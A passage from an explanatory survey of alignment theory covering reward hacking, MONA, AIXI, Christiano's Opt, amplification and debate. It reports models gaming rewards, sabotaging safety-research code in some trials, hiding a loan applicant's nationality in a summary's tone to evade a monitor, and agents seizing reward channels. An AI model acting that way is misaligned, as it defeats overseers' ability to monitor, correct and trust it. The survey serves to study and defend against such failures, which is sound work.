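They then looked for the effect in Mixtral, an open language model. One copy of the model played a student. The learner, which started from the same model, played a teacher and earned reward when a separate classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The learner had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode. It learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing too. The classifier scored this silence as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5, and the learner could fit many of these exchanges into one episode. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, silence was the predictable continuation, so it used almost none.

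A limit of 10 nats lets the learner make a pattern about 22,000 times more likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the predictor must have overestimated the chance. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat learner 89% of the time. The experiment consisted of a handful of training runs on one toy task, and Cohen and colleagues say the results don't directly confirm the theorem. The results do show that a limit on the average penalty per token would be misleading, since a long conversation spreads the penalty for one bad turn over many tokens.

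The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. If three such hypotheses give the lever probabilities of 1%, 0.2% and 0, the predictor gives it 0. So long as the true hypothesis is among those still plausible, staying close to this predictor means staying at least as close to the trusted humans. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a predictor efficiently, and it relies on realisability, like the learners in the previous section that decline to answer.

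### Does training on reward produce a reward-seeker?

These results describe agents that choose actions because they expect reward to follow. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training on reward need not produce such agents. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

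In Turner's account, reward is an input to an algorithm that changes a network. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that produced that action, such as recognising rubbish and steering the arm. When the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it has no particular reason to press the button itself. Doing so would reinforce button-pressing, which a robot that has come to pursue clean floors would have a reason to avoid.

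An obvious objection is that training selects for high reward and so for systems that pursue it. Turner answers that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people don't generally aim for it.

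Some algorithms are proven to converge on the policy that earns the most reward under conditions such as thorough exploration, but a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner grants that AIXI, the ideal agent built on Solomonoff's mixture, would maximise its reward, but doubts that any real training process approaches it.

In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to policy-gradient methods, which strengthen actions that led to reward and do not plan ahead. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question from 2024, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with him and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The case for this is strongest for systems that plan. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero is rewarded for winning and searches for moves that lead to a win. *Two notions of a goal*, a reply from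 2025, points out that a model that has finished training only acts, whereas one that keeps learning in use acts and changes at the same time, as people do. Turner's robot is easiest to picture as a model that has finished training.

Turner has since become less confident in his 2022 assumption that a system would form its goals before it understood reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so this later training could strengthen a tendency to pursue it. He still expects that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

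If Turner is right, real training tends to produce boxes that don't meet Christiano's stronger guarantee. For example, a robot that ignores an unguarded reward button earns less reward than it would with a simple modification that made it press the button. This makes the tampering arguments less worrying, but it also undermines the safety valve of offering the system a harmless chance to cheat. If the system declines, overseers can't infer that their defences have no flaw, because it may not be trying to maximise reward at all.

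### Reward hacking in production training

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject. The most common examples in language models are coding shortcuts, such as hard-coding the answers a test expects. Turner distinguishes these from tampering with the reward for its own sake, since a model can learn a shortcut without having reward as a goal. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, models trained on a series of increasingly serious shortcuts rewrote their own reward function in well under 1% of trials.

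Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat for reward. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents or prompts describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in production environments they knew to be vulnerable. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that the test software counted as success. As the researchers expected, the model learned to cheat.

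The model's behaviour elsewhere got worse at about the same time. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. Further safety training on ordinary chat made it behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained on longer tasks where it acted as an agent.

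The researchers changed one line of the instructions to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its misaligned behaviour outside the training tasks fell by 75–90%. Similarly, in the insecure-code experiment in the previous section, a legitimate reason for the code removed the wider effect.

These findings fit neither simple picture of a reward learner. Sabotaging a safety project earned the model nothing, so a pure reward maximiser would have had no reason to do it. The same cheating also led to very different conduct under different instructions, so the rewards alone can't have determined what the model learned. This supports Turner's view of reward as something that shapes a model, but the resulting behaviour is hardly reassuring. The researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments where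 cheating worked, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training has this effect.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove one incentive to hack without having to detect any hacking. Their concern is with hacks that need several steps, where an early action makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, credits an action only with

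r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer already expects to be useful. In effect, every step becomes an episode of its own, as in Christiano's mechanism.

*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* uses a causal graph like Everitt and Hutter's to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent could still gain by deceiving the overseer about the present step.

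Three experiments compared the methods using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A grader rewarded tests for being correct but not for being thorough. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its programs then passed. It scored well on the reward and badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA had a lower reward and wrote better programs. (The researchers had to tell the model at the start to be a bad programmer, because it already did these tasks too well to show any improvement.)

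In the second experiment, the model summarised an artificial loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the right decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time, so the model could earn much more reward by conveying nationality in the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of it. In all five runs, the agent given ordinary training evaded the monitor and scored higher than would be possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the information in the summary's tone, in one example describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's accuracy collapsed and the MONA agent's stayed the same.

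The third environment was a small grid on which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to push one block in front of the camera and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one block, as intended. Adding noise to its approval signal made it less reliable at the task, but even with a lot of noise, an agent could still do the task without hacking at some planning horizon.

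Approval has to be based on what the overseer expects, not on what happened next. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model then made, the agent learned to pass the nationality to the copy and the hack returned. This counts against Christiano's suggestion that Hugh wait for the results before he scores a plan. Waiting helps him judge a plan whose results he can trust, but it also rewards plans that alter what he will see.

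MONA can make good strategies harder to learn when the overseer doesn't recognise them as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where one of its moves at first looked like a blunder to experts. An overseer would probably not have approved that move, so a MONA agent would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, where they think closer monitoring is the better response. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take one step. In their programming task, the agent could write the expected outputs of its tests into the program in a single step, and MONA would reward it for doing so.

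## Unlimited computation and perfect search

The learners described so far only have to match a person or a fixed set of rivals. Theorists also ask what a programmer could do with unlimited computation or perfect search. Some of the difficulty of alignment might come from slow computers or weak search, and assuming those limits away lets theorists see which problems remain.

### A box that runs any program in one step

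Christiano's most generous assumption is a box that runs any algorithm in a single time step. *The steering problem* calls this ability "degenerate" and says it is in some sense Hugh-level at every precisely stated task. A programmer could use it to break a cipher by trying every key. She could also give it an exact definition of a good conference and have it compare every possible schedule and return the best.

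The box wouldn't help her write the definition, and if she left something out, a stronger search could make the omission more harmful. Suppose she remembers to count the quality of the talks but forgets the price of a ticket. A limited search might produce slightly better talks at a slightly higher price, while an exhaustive one would raise the price by any amount for even a slight improvement in the talks. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a similar agent that receives only part of its principal's goals and works in a world with limited resources. Because resources are limited, the agent can improve the things its goal mentions by using up the things the goal leaves out.

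Unlimited computation removes one obstacle from Christiano's question-answering scheme, because the box could run the ten thousand years of deliberation if somebody had specified the user as a program. The programmer would still have to decide what happens during those years and whether to trust a strange-looking result.

### Why study machines that nobody can build

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends this kind of work in *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the website Arbital. His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must contain a hidden person. He was right, but he also claimed to show that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move does.

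Claude Shannon's 1950 paper, the first on computer chess, described a program that would play perfectly by searching the whole tree of legal moves. The tree is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could finish the search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what a chess machine had to do.

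Yudkowsky concludes that people who couldn't write a program for a task even with unlimited computing power are confused about the task. He suggests testing this by trying to outline the program. Someone who believes that a chess program should "evaluate the ideal goodness of each move" will find that she doesn't know what to write in the module that determines goodness.

He gives three further reasons. First, an exact specification lets people agree on what follows from an idea. Second, more capable systems may show fewer quirks of their algorithms, as modern chess programs seem simply to make good moves. Third, the AI algorithms of the time were often poorly suited to demonstrating the problems he expected in advanced systems. This last reason is dated, since, as a reader notes on the page, "current" refers to algorithms from a decade ago, and researchers can now study reward hacking in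 production models.

Yudkowsky admits that errors persist longer when nobody can run the code. A theorist may also assume away the hard part of the problem. For example, an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals could check those goals by simulating the successor exactly, but it would then have to be larger than the successor, so each generation would be weaker than the last. The theorist may also hide the hard part in a symbol. To handle an agent that might drop an anvil on its own head, for instance, she may add a term for "all effects of the agent's actions on itself" without explaining how to calculate it.

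A more basic objection is that people may not need to find an unbounded solution to a task before finding a practical one. Any practical solution is also an unbounded one, since a program that runs on a laptop also runs on a bigger computer, but this doesn't show that people will find the unbounded solution first. For example, developers have trained assistants that follow instructions in ordinary language, though nobody has defined what being helpful consists of. A defender of Yudkowsky's method could reply that the lack of such a definition is why nobody can say with confidence how these assistants would behave if they became much more capable.

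### AIXI

The best-known unbounded agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. His longer exposition, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains that it takes an ordinary decision-theoretic agent and replaces the unknown true probabilities of its environment with Solomonoff's universal mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes a simple version in one line:

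aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

AIXI runs for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum covers every program q that would produce a given history of observations and rewards when a universal computer U runs it on the agent's actions. The weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, is Solomonoff's, and programs that contradict what has already happened drop out.
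- The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life.
- The alternating sums and maximisations are the planning. AIXI averages over what the environment might do after each action, and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later cycle, given what it will have seen by then.

Suppose only two programs fit the past. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.6 in both. Lever B always gives 0 in the first program and 1 in the second, which is one bit longer and so has half the weight. The probabilities are therefore 2/3 and 1/3. With one cycle left, AIXI pulls A, because B's expected reward is only 0.33. With ten cycles left, it starts with B. If B gives 1, AIXI stays with it and collects 10 in total. If B gives 0, AIXI switches to A and collects 5.4. The expected total is 6.93, compared with 6 for pulling A every time. The formula has no separate term for exploration,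 but AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to add more reward later than it gives up now.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats AIXI as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, including ours.

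The limit also depends on the universal computer U, which determines which programs are short. In prediction, changing U alters the error bounds only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015) found in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky choice of U can make AIXI misbehave drastically. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes one of their examples, the "dogmatic prior", which gives heavy weight to a world that provides no further reward if the agent departs from some arbitrary policy. If the policy is to pull lever A, AIXI never tries lever B, so it never sees the evidence against its belief. A predictor can't get stuck like this, because it sees the next item whatever it guessed.

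Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Hutter had listed Pareto optimality among AIXI's merits in 2012, but even an agent that never moves has this property.

No program can compute AIXI. Even Christiano's one-step box would not produce it exactly, because AIXI's actions are only the limit of an endless series of approximations. Practical small-scale approximations exist. Hutter reports that one, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large network to predict internet text is a rough, computationally feasible approximation of universal prediction, but they acknowledge that the theory has had little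 influence on modern AI.

For alignment, AIXI's main use is to make questions exact. *Unbounded analysis* calls it a watershed because when somebody pointed out that AIXI would try to seize its own reward channel, nobody could answer that they had meant a different agent. But agreeing on the formula did not settle what the agent would do. In 2012 Hutter thought that a robot with an AIXI brain would probably not hack its own reward system, since it might die and lose its future reward, though he listed manipulating or threatening its teacher as a way for it to get more. Ten years later he co-wrote the argument in the previous section that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its reward. (The formula also places AIXI outside the world it acts on, which makes questions about its own survival harder to pose.)

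### Opt, a box that finds the best input

Christiano (2019), in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, considers a much weaker box called Opt. The programmer gives it a program U that assigns a number to every string of n bits, and it returns the string with the highest number:

Opt(U) = arg max_x U(x).

Opt needs only n times as much computation as evaluating U once, whereas brute force would take 2ⁿ evaluations. To break a cipher with a 128-bit key, the programmer would write a U that returns 1 if a key turns the message into readable text and 0 otherwise. Opt would find the key with as much computation as 128 attempts, while brute force might need 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts.

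Since a string of bits can encode a program, Opt can also search for programs, which makes it vaguely similar to machine learning. Christiano uses this to sketch a simple unaligned AI as a benchmark:

1. Collect data from many sensors, one of which is a reward channel.
2. Call Opt to find a program M that predicts these data well.
3. Call Opt again to find a policy π that earns a high reward when it interacts with M.

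This agent is roughly AIXI with one good program in place of the weighted mixture. If its owner gives it a long time horizon and a reward channel that is hard to influence, it may competently acquire influence over the world to earn its reward.

An aligned competitor would have to acquire influence as effectively as the unaligned benchmark. It would then use that influence to give people security and the resources to reflect and grow wiser, while staying responsive to their instructions. It would also have to use little more computation than the benchmark. Ideally, the extra computation would shrink towards zero as a proportion of the total as the models became more complex, and at worst it would be a constant factor. A safe design that needed a thousand calls to Opt for every two in the benchmark would not be competitive.

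#### Asking for what the policy knows

Christiano's partial proposal uses Opt to find a second policy, π⁺, which answers questions using "everything π knows". People could then ask it "What's the best thing to do in this situation?" and benefit from whatever π had worked out about gaining influence. He hopes that π⁺ would also know enough about human preferences to accept correction. The proposal needs an objective that rewards good answers, and an argument that some suitable π⁺ is only slightly more complicated than π.

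He calls "everything π knows" a slippery phrase, and uses it to mean what an idealised Bayesian would believe after learning that π earns a high reward. Suppose π moves its owner's savings out of a certain bank. Somebody who knew only that π does well would conclude from the move that the bank was probably in trouble, even if nothing in π stated this. Nobody has turned this idea into an objective that a programmer could give to Opt. The reporter in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published two years later, has much the same task.

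#### Why the box has to stay closed

In the comments on Christiano's proposal, computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that no real algorithm could do what Opt does in the worst case, and asked whether a competitor would therefore have to use Opt as a black box. Christiano agreed. If U returns 1 for a single string and 0 for all the others, an algorithm that can only evaluate U has to try about half the strings on average. A competitor that searched without Opt would be exponentially slower.

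A searcher that can read U's code might find a shortcut, but whether one always exists is a famous open problem. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain searches of this kind take exponentially long. A correct refutation would not imply that anyone could search with n evaluations.

Christiano also considers a version of Opt that actually requires 2ⁿ evaluations. The benchmark built from it would be a terrible AI, but it should be easier to compete with, because an aligned rival could inspect Opt's internal computation and use what it found. If researchers couldn't compete with even this benchmark, he would feel relatively pessimistic about aligning machine learning.

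#### What Opt cannot search for

Christiano would normally train something like π⁺ by iterated amplification, in which a person works with copies of the current AI to supervise the training of the next one. Each round would need another call to Opt, and the benchmark makes only two. He allows one exception, for a series in which each policy's overseers are half its size. A million-bit policy would have overseers of half a million bits, which would have overseers of a quarter of a million, and so on. The whole series adds up to less than two million bits and uses about twice the resources of the last policy alone.

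Opt is also limited to questions whose answers an ordinary program can check. Dai suggested, and Christiano agreed, that it belongs to a lower class of computational power than amplification or debate. Another commenter explained that, for safety, this means a programmer can use Opt to find an input on which a given policy behaves badly, but not to find a policy that has no such inputs. The second search is impossible because U would have to call Opt to score each candidate policy, and the function that Opt searches can't itself call Opt.

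She can still build a system whose worst case is to do nothing. She obtains a policy by any method, uses Opt to search for an input on which it misbehaves, and doesn't run the policy if Opt finds one. This requires a program that recognises misbehaviour. One commenter doubted that anyone could write it, and Christiano replied that he hoped to get most of it from Opt as well. Real developers don't have Opt and can test only a sample of inputs. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center describes its plan as estimating the probability of catastrophic failure from the model's internal structure, without waiting for a failure to appear in testing.

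Christiano would also welcome a proof that nobody can align Opt, since it would show what a solution for more realistic systems must look like. Dai warned that the task might be impossible even if no clear argument shows it. He noted that cryptographers generally can't prove that a cipher is unbreakable, and instead rely on many clever people having failed to break it.

### Should an AI consider every plan?

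AIXI and Christiano's benchmark both choose the highest-scoring option among all the possibilities. Alex Turner thinks this is a misleading model of intelligence and an unwise design. He describes many alignment proposals as combining an actor that suggests plans with a grader that scores them. Any realistic grader will give high scores to some bad plans, so an actor that searches every possible plan for the highest score is, in effect, searching for the grader's mistakes.

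The more plans a search covers, the more likely it is to find one that fools the grader. If one plan in a billion fools the grader into giving it a perfect score, someone who thinks of ten plans and picks the best will almost certainly never encounter one. Opt searches every plan that 100 bits can describe. About 10²¹ of those plans would fool the grader, and Opt would return one of them unless an honest plan also earned a perfect score.

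The actor can exploit such a mistake without tampering with anything, so it doesn't help to have the agent judge future plans by its current reward function, which already contains the mistake. Turner is also about 90% confident that developers won't manage to secure a grader against the actor, even if the grader is reasonably smarter.

Turner compares a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard with a child who wants to work hard. They behave alike while they are young, but as the first child gets cleverer, he has more reason to study her blind spots. The second can also misjudge a plan, but he isn't searching for plans that he will misjudge. Turner therefore wants researchers to give up designs that motivate an AI by its overseer's ratings, which would include Christiano's scheme if the learner pursued Hugh's scores. He accepts that the danger is small when the AI has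 only a few possible actions, but he thinks that three paragraphs of English already leave room for seriously manipulative answers.

One reply is that the model can be informative even if real systems don't examine every plan, as long as stronger optimisation brings them closer to it. Christiano made a version of this point to Dai. Training improves a network through a long series of small steps, and he said each step feels very similar to generating some options and keeping the best. He would be surprised if people could align training without being able to align that simpler process, though he thought the long series of steps might help.

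In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, Ajeya Cotra puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a powerful model not to do whatever earns the most reward in training. She argues that they are claiming to know a particular way training consistently falls short of the optimum. She would want to see researchers predict such shortfalls correctly many times before she relied on one.

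These replies are mainly about what training selects, whereas Turner's objection is about what the finished system looks for when it plans. The evidence favours the replies on the first point. In the loan experiment in the previous section, ordinary reinforcement learning got round the monitor without trying every possible summary. Developers have some control over the second point. A program that has a model draft a thousand plans and carries out the highest-scoring one is much more exposed to the grader's mistakes than a program that carries out the first draft.

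## Building larger systems out of boxes

A developer who doesn't want to depend on one very strong search can divide a hard question among many weaker calls to a model. Theorists hope that the combined system will answer questions that no single call could, while each step stays simple enough for a person to check. The two main designs are amplification, in which a person splits up the question and combines the answers, and debate, in which two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a judge.

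### Amplification

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering a question with access to a model M. In imitative amplification, developers train M to imitate the answers from Amp(M). The human then works with the improved M, which makes the pair more capable, and the developers train M again.

Suppose a hospital asks whether it should bake its own bread.

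1. Hugh receives the question and asks two simpler ones: what the hospital pays for bread each day, and what it would cost to bake the same bread.
2. A copy of Hugh takes the question about the present cost. He asks how many loaves the hospital buys and at what price, hears that it buys 300 at £1.20, and answers £360.
3. Another copy takes the question about baking. He asks for the daily cost of ingredients and energy, of wages and of the oven, hears £90, £240 and £20, and answers £350.
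4. Hugh compares the two figures and answers yes, because the hospital would save £10 a day.

Nobody handles more than three numbers. In real training there is only one Hugh, and the model M replaces the copies. At first M might be able to give only the facts at the bottom of the tree, such as the price of a loaf. Hugh uses these to work out the cost of baking, and M learns to give that cost directly. In the next round he can answer the hospital's question with two calls to M. Each round lets M replace a tree one level deeper.

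If this went on forever, M would match a human who consults copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger notes that reaching it would take an infinitely large model, infinite training data and infinite training time.

The overseer scheme in *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* has a similar structure. It uses a single predictor at every level, because the program attaches the level's number to each question. But in that scheme Hugh scores the learner's proposed answer, whereas in imitative amplification he writes the answer himself, so the model can't gain by persuading him that its own bad answer is good. Hubinger points out that a model that optimised for more than its current answer could still gain by giving Hugh simpler and less useful help, since that might make him easier to predict.

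Whether HCH would be safe depends on the people in it. Hubinger's reason for optimism is that the limit consists entirely of humans and developers can control what those humans do. But somebody in the tree might follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose, and ideas might spread through it because they are catchy. (The argument also assumes that the trained model does nothing except imitate, which matching answers would not prove.)

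Whether HCH would be capable depends on whether people can always break a task they can't do into parts they can do. Hubinger gives flashes of insight as a possible exception. Working out the cost of bread is easy to divide into parts, but it is less clear how to divide the task of translating a joke.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose Hugh splits a question in two, his copies split each half in two again, and so on through ten levels. The tree contains 1,023 calls. If each call independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. With twenty levels there would be more than a million calls, and a run without errors would practically never happen.

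Some errors don't change the final answer. The hospital should still bake its own bread if the ingredients cost £92 a day instead of £90, but not if they cost £105. The effect of an error therefore depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to the part that contains it.

Taking a majority vote among several copies of the model reduces errors to the extent that the copies err independently. With three fully independent copies voting on every call, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, and the whole tree is free of error 99.7% of the time. But copies of one model have the same weights, so they will often get the same questions wrong. If one error in ten is a misconception that all three copies share, the tree is free of error about 90% of the time. If they share every error, voting doesn't help and the figure is 36% again.

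Dependence between different calls in the tree can make error-free runs more common. In the extreme case, where all 1,023 calls go wrong together, 99.9% of trees contain no error and the rest are wrong throughout. A developer would have to know which kind of dependence her model has to judge how reliable the tree is.

She could also look for the errors. In Christiano's scheme for checking a count of primes, a random path down the tree had one chance in 8,000 of reaching the single mistake. Debate instead lets an opponent who wants to find the mistake choose the path.

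### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training AI systems on the following game:

1. Two systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss.

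*AI Safety via Debate* uses the example of two debaters advising someone on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. Each reply addresses the point that matters most, so the debate follows one path through the tree of everything the two could have said, and the judge never hears about Bali's beaches, for example. Irving and colleagues argue that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game.

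Once trained, a system can give its answer without a debate. The debate proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### What a limited judge could settle

To see how far the game might reach, they replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then compare the questions H can settle, with and without help, to three standard classes in complexity theory:

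- **P** contains the questions that a polynomial-time program can answer alone. This corresponds to supervised learning.
- **NP** contains the questions for which H can check a "yes" once somebody supplies the right evidence x. In symbols, the answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x), which reads "there is an x such that H accepts q and x". This corresponds to training one agent by reinforcement learning on a task people can judge but not do. Opt, the search box of the previous section, finds such an x.
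- **PSPACE** contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

A debate in which Alice and Bob each make one statement settles questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Alice wins if she can find a statement x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes. Longer debates add more alternations, giving ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). By a textbook result, every question in PSPACE can be written in this form with polynomially many turns, so for each one there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE contains much harder questions than NP.

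Debate is a kind of interactive proof, in which a weak checker learns the answer to a hard question by questioning powerful parties it doesn't trust. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The judge asks her to split her count, and she says that four are in 1–8 and three in 9–16. Bob says that the count for 9–16 is false. She then claims two in 9–12 and one in 13–16, and he disputes the count for 9–12. She claims one in 9–10 and one in 11–12, and he disputes the count for 9–10. She then claims that 9 is prime, and the judge can check that it is 3 × 3. The judge has only added small numbers and tested whether one of them is prime. Checking a claimed count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take about a hundred rounds, although the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers.

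The judge may not need to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of it a judge has to inspect. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, so for a circuit of about a million (2²⁰) gates the judge could decide after reading 23 bits.

These results assume optimal play and place no limit on the debaters' computation. Bob must know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, which for the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ requires an enormous count. The theorem also assumes that H judges the last small claim correctly, and it doesn't address whether training would find optimal play. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and don't expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

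### Flaws that neither debater can find

The assumption about computation matters because of the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. In this problem, a dishonest debater makes an argument that both sides know to be flawed but neither can refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with her example of testing for primes.

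Let x be the product of two very large secret primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. (The RSA encryption system relies on this.) Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. He picks a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and they continue. If he guesses at each of six levels, he has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the range that contains a given factor every time. If he ends up in a range with no factor, Alice's last claim is true and she wins.

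Bob could show the judge the quick test instead. But if the rules let a debater reject an argument without finding the flaw, a dishonest Bob could reject correct arguments the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscation arose naturally in Barnes's work, so the problem isn't limited to contrived mathematics. Obfuscation also affects amplification, since Hugh could find every part of an answer plausible and combine the parts into a false conclusion.

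#### Writing the whole argument down

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the problem by doing without repeated splitting.

1. Alice writes out her complete argument in steps that a person could judge one at a time.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step.

Bob can carry out the same procedure as Alice and look for the first line where his result differs from hers, so his problem is no harder than hers was. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and that a dishonest one gains no advantage from exponentially more.

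This replaces the assumption of unlimited debaters with the assumption that a complete, human-checkable argument exists and is short enough to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a significant sacrifice. A system submitting a large software change would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An argument with ten branches at each of six levels has a million endpoints, and the debaters would have to cover them all even though the judge looks at only one.

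#### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate keeps the repeated splitting but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into a few subclaims, with an agreed rule for how the answer follows from them.
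3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. Alice earns a reward if these imply a figure for the original question in the direction she named, and pays a penalty if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim and they repeat the process on it. At the bottom, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

If Bob gave the question a probability of 30%, Alice said "too low", and Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply 50%, Alice gains 0.2 on average. A multiplier raises the stakes each round, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an inconsistency recovers more than she lost earlier.

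Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give the original claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a probability of 90%. These probabilities are consistent because he also gives zero probability to all ten subclaims being true together. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is true about 90% of the time, so she can't predict the direction of his error and gains nothing from it.

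The theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of levels and ρ a measure of how fragile the argument is. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable enough, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average to

(probability that her answers are right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if Bob has enough computation. An Alice who maximises her earnings must therefore be right on nearly every question.

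However, the margin is thin. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the bound is about 0.0039 for an Alice who is always right and about 0.0035 for one who is right 90% of the time. For the theorem to distinguish them, η has to be well below 0.0004, and the computation Bob needs grows with 1/η². It also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each claim has to be split into only a few.

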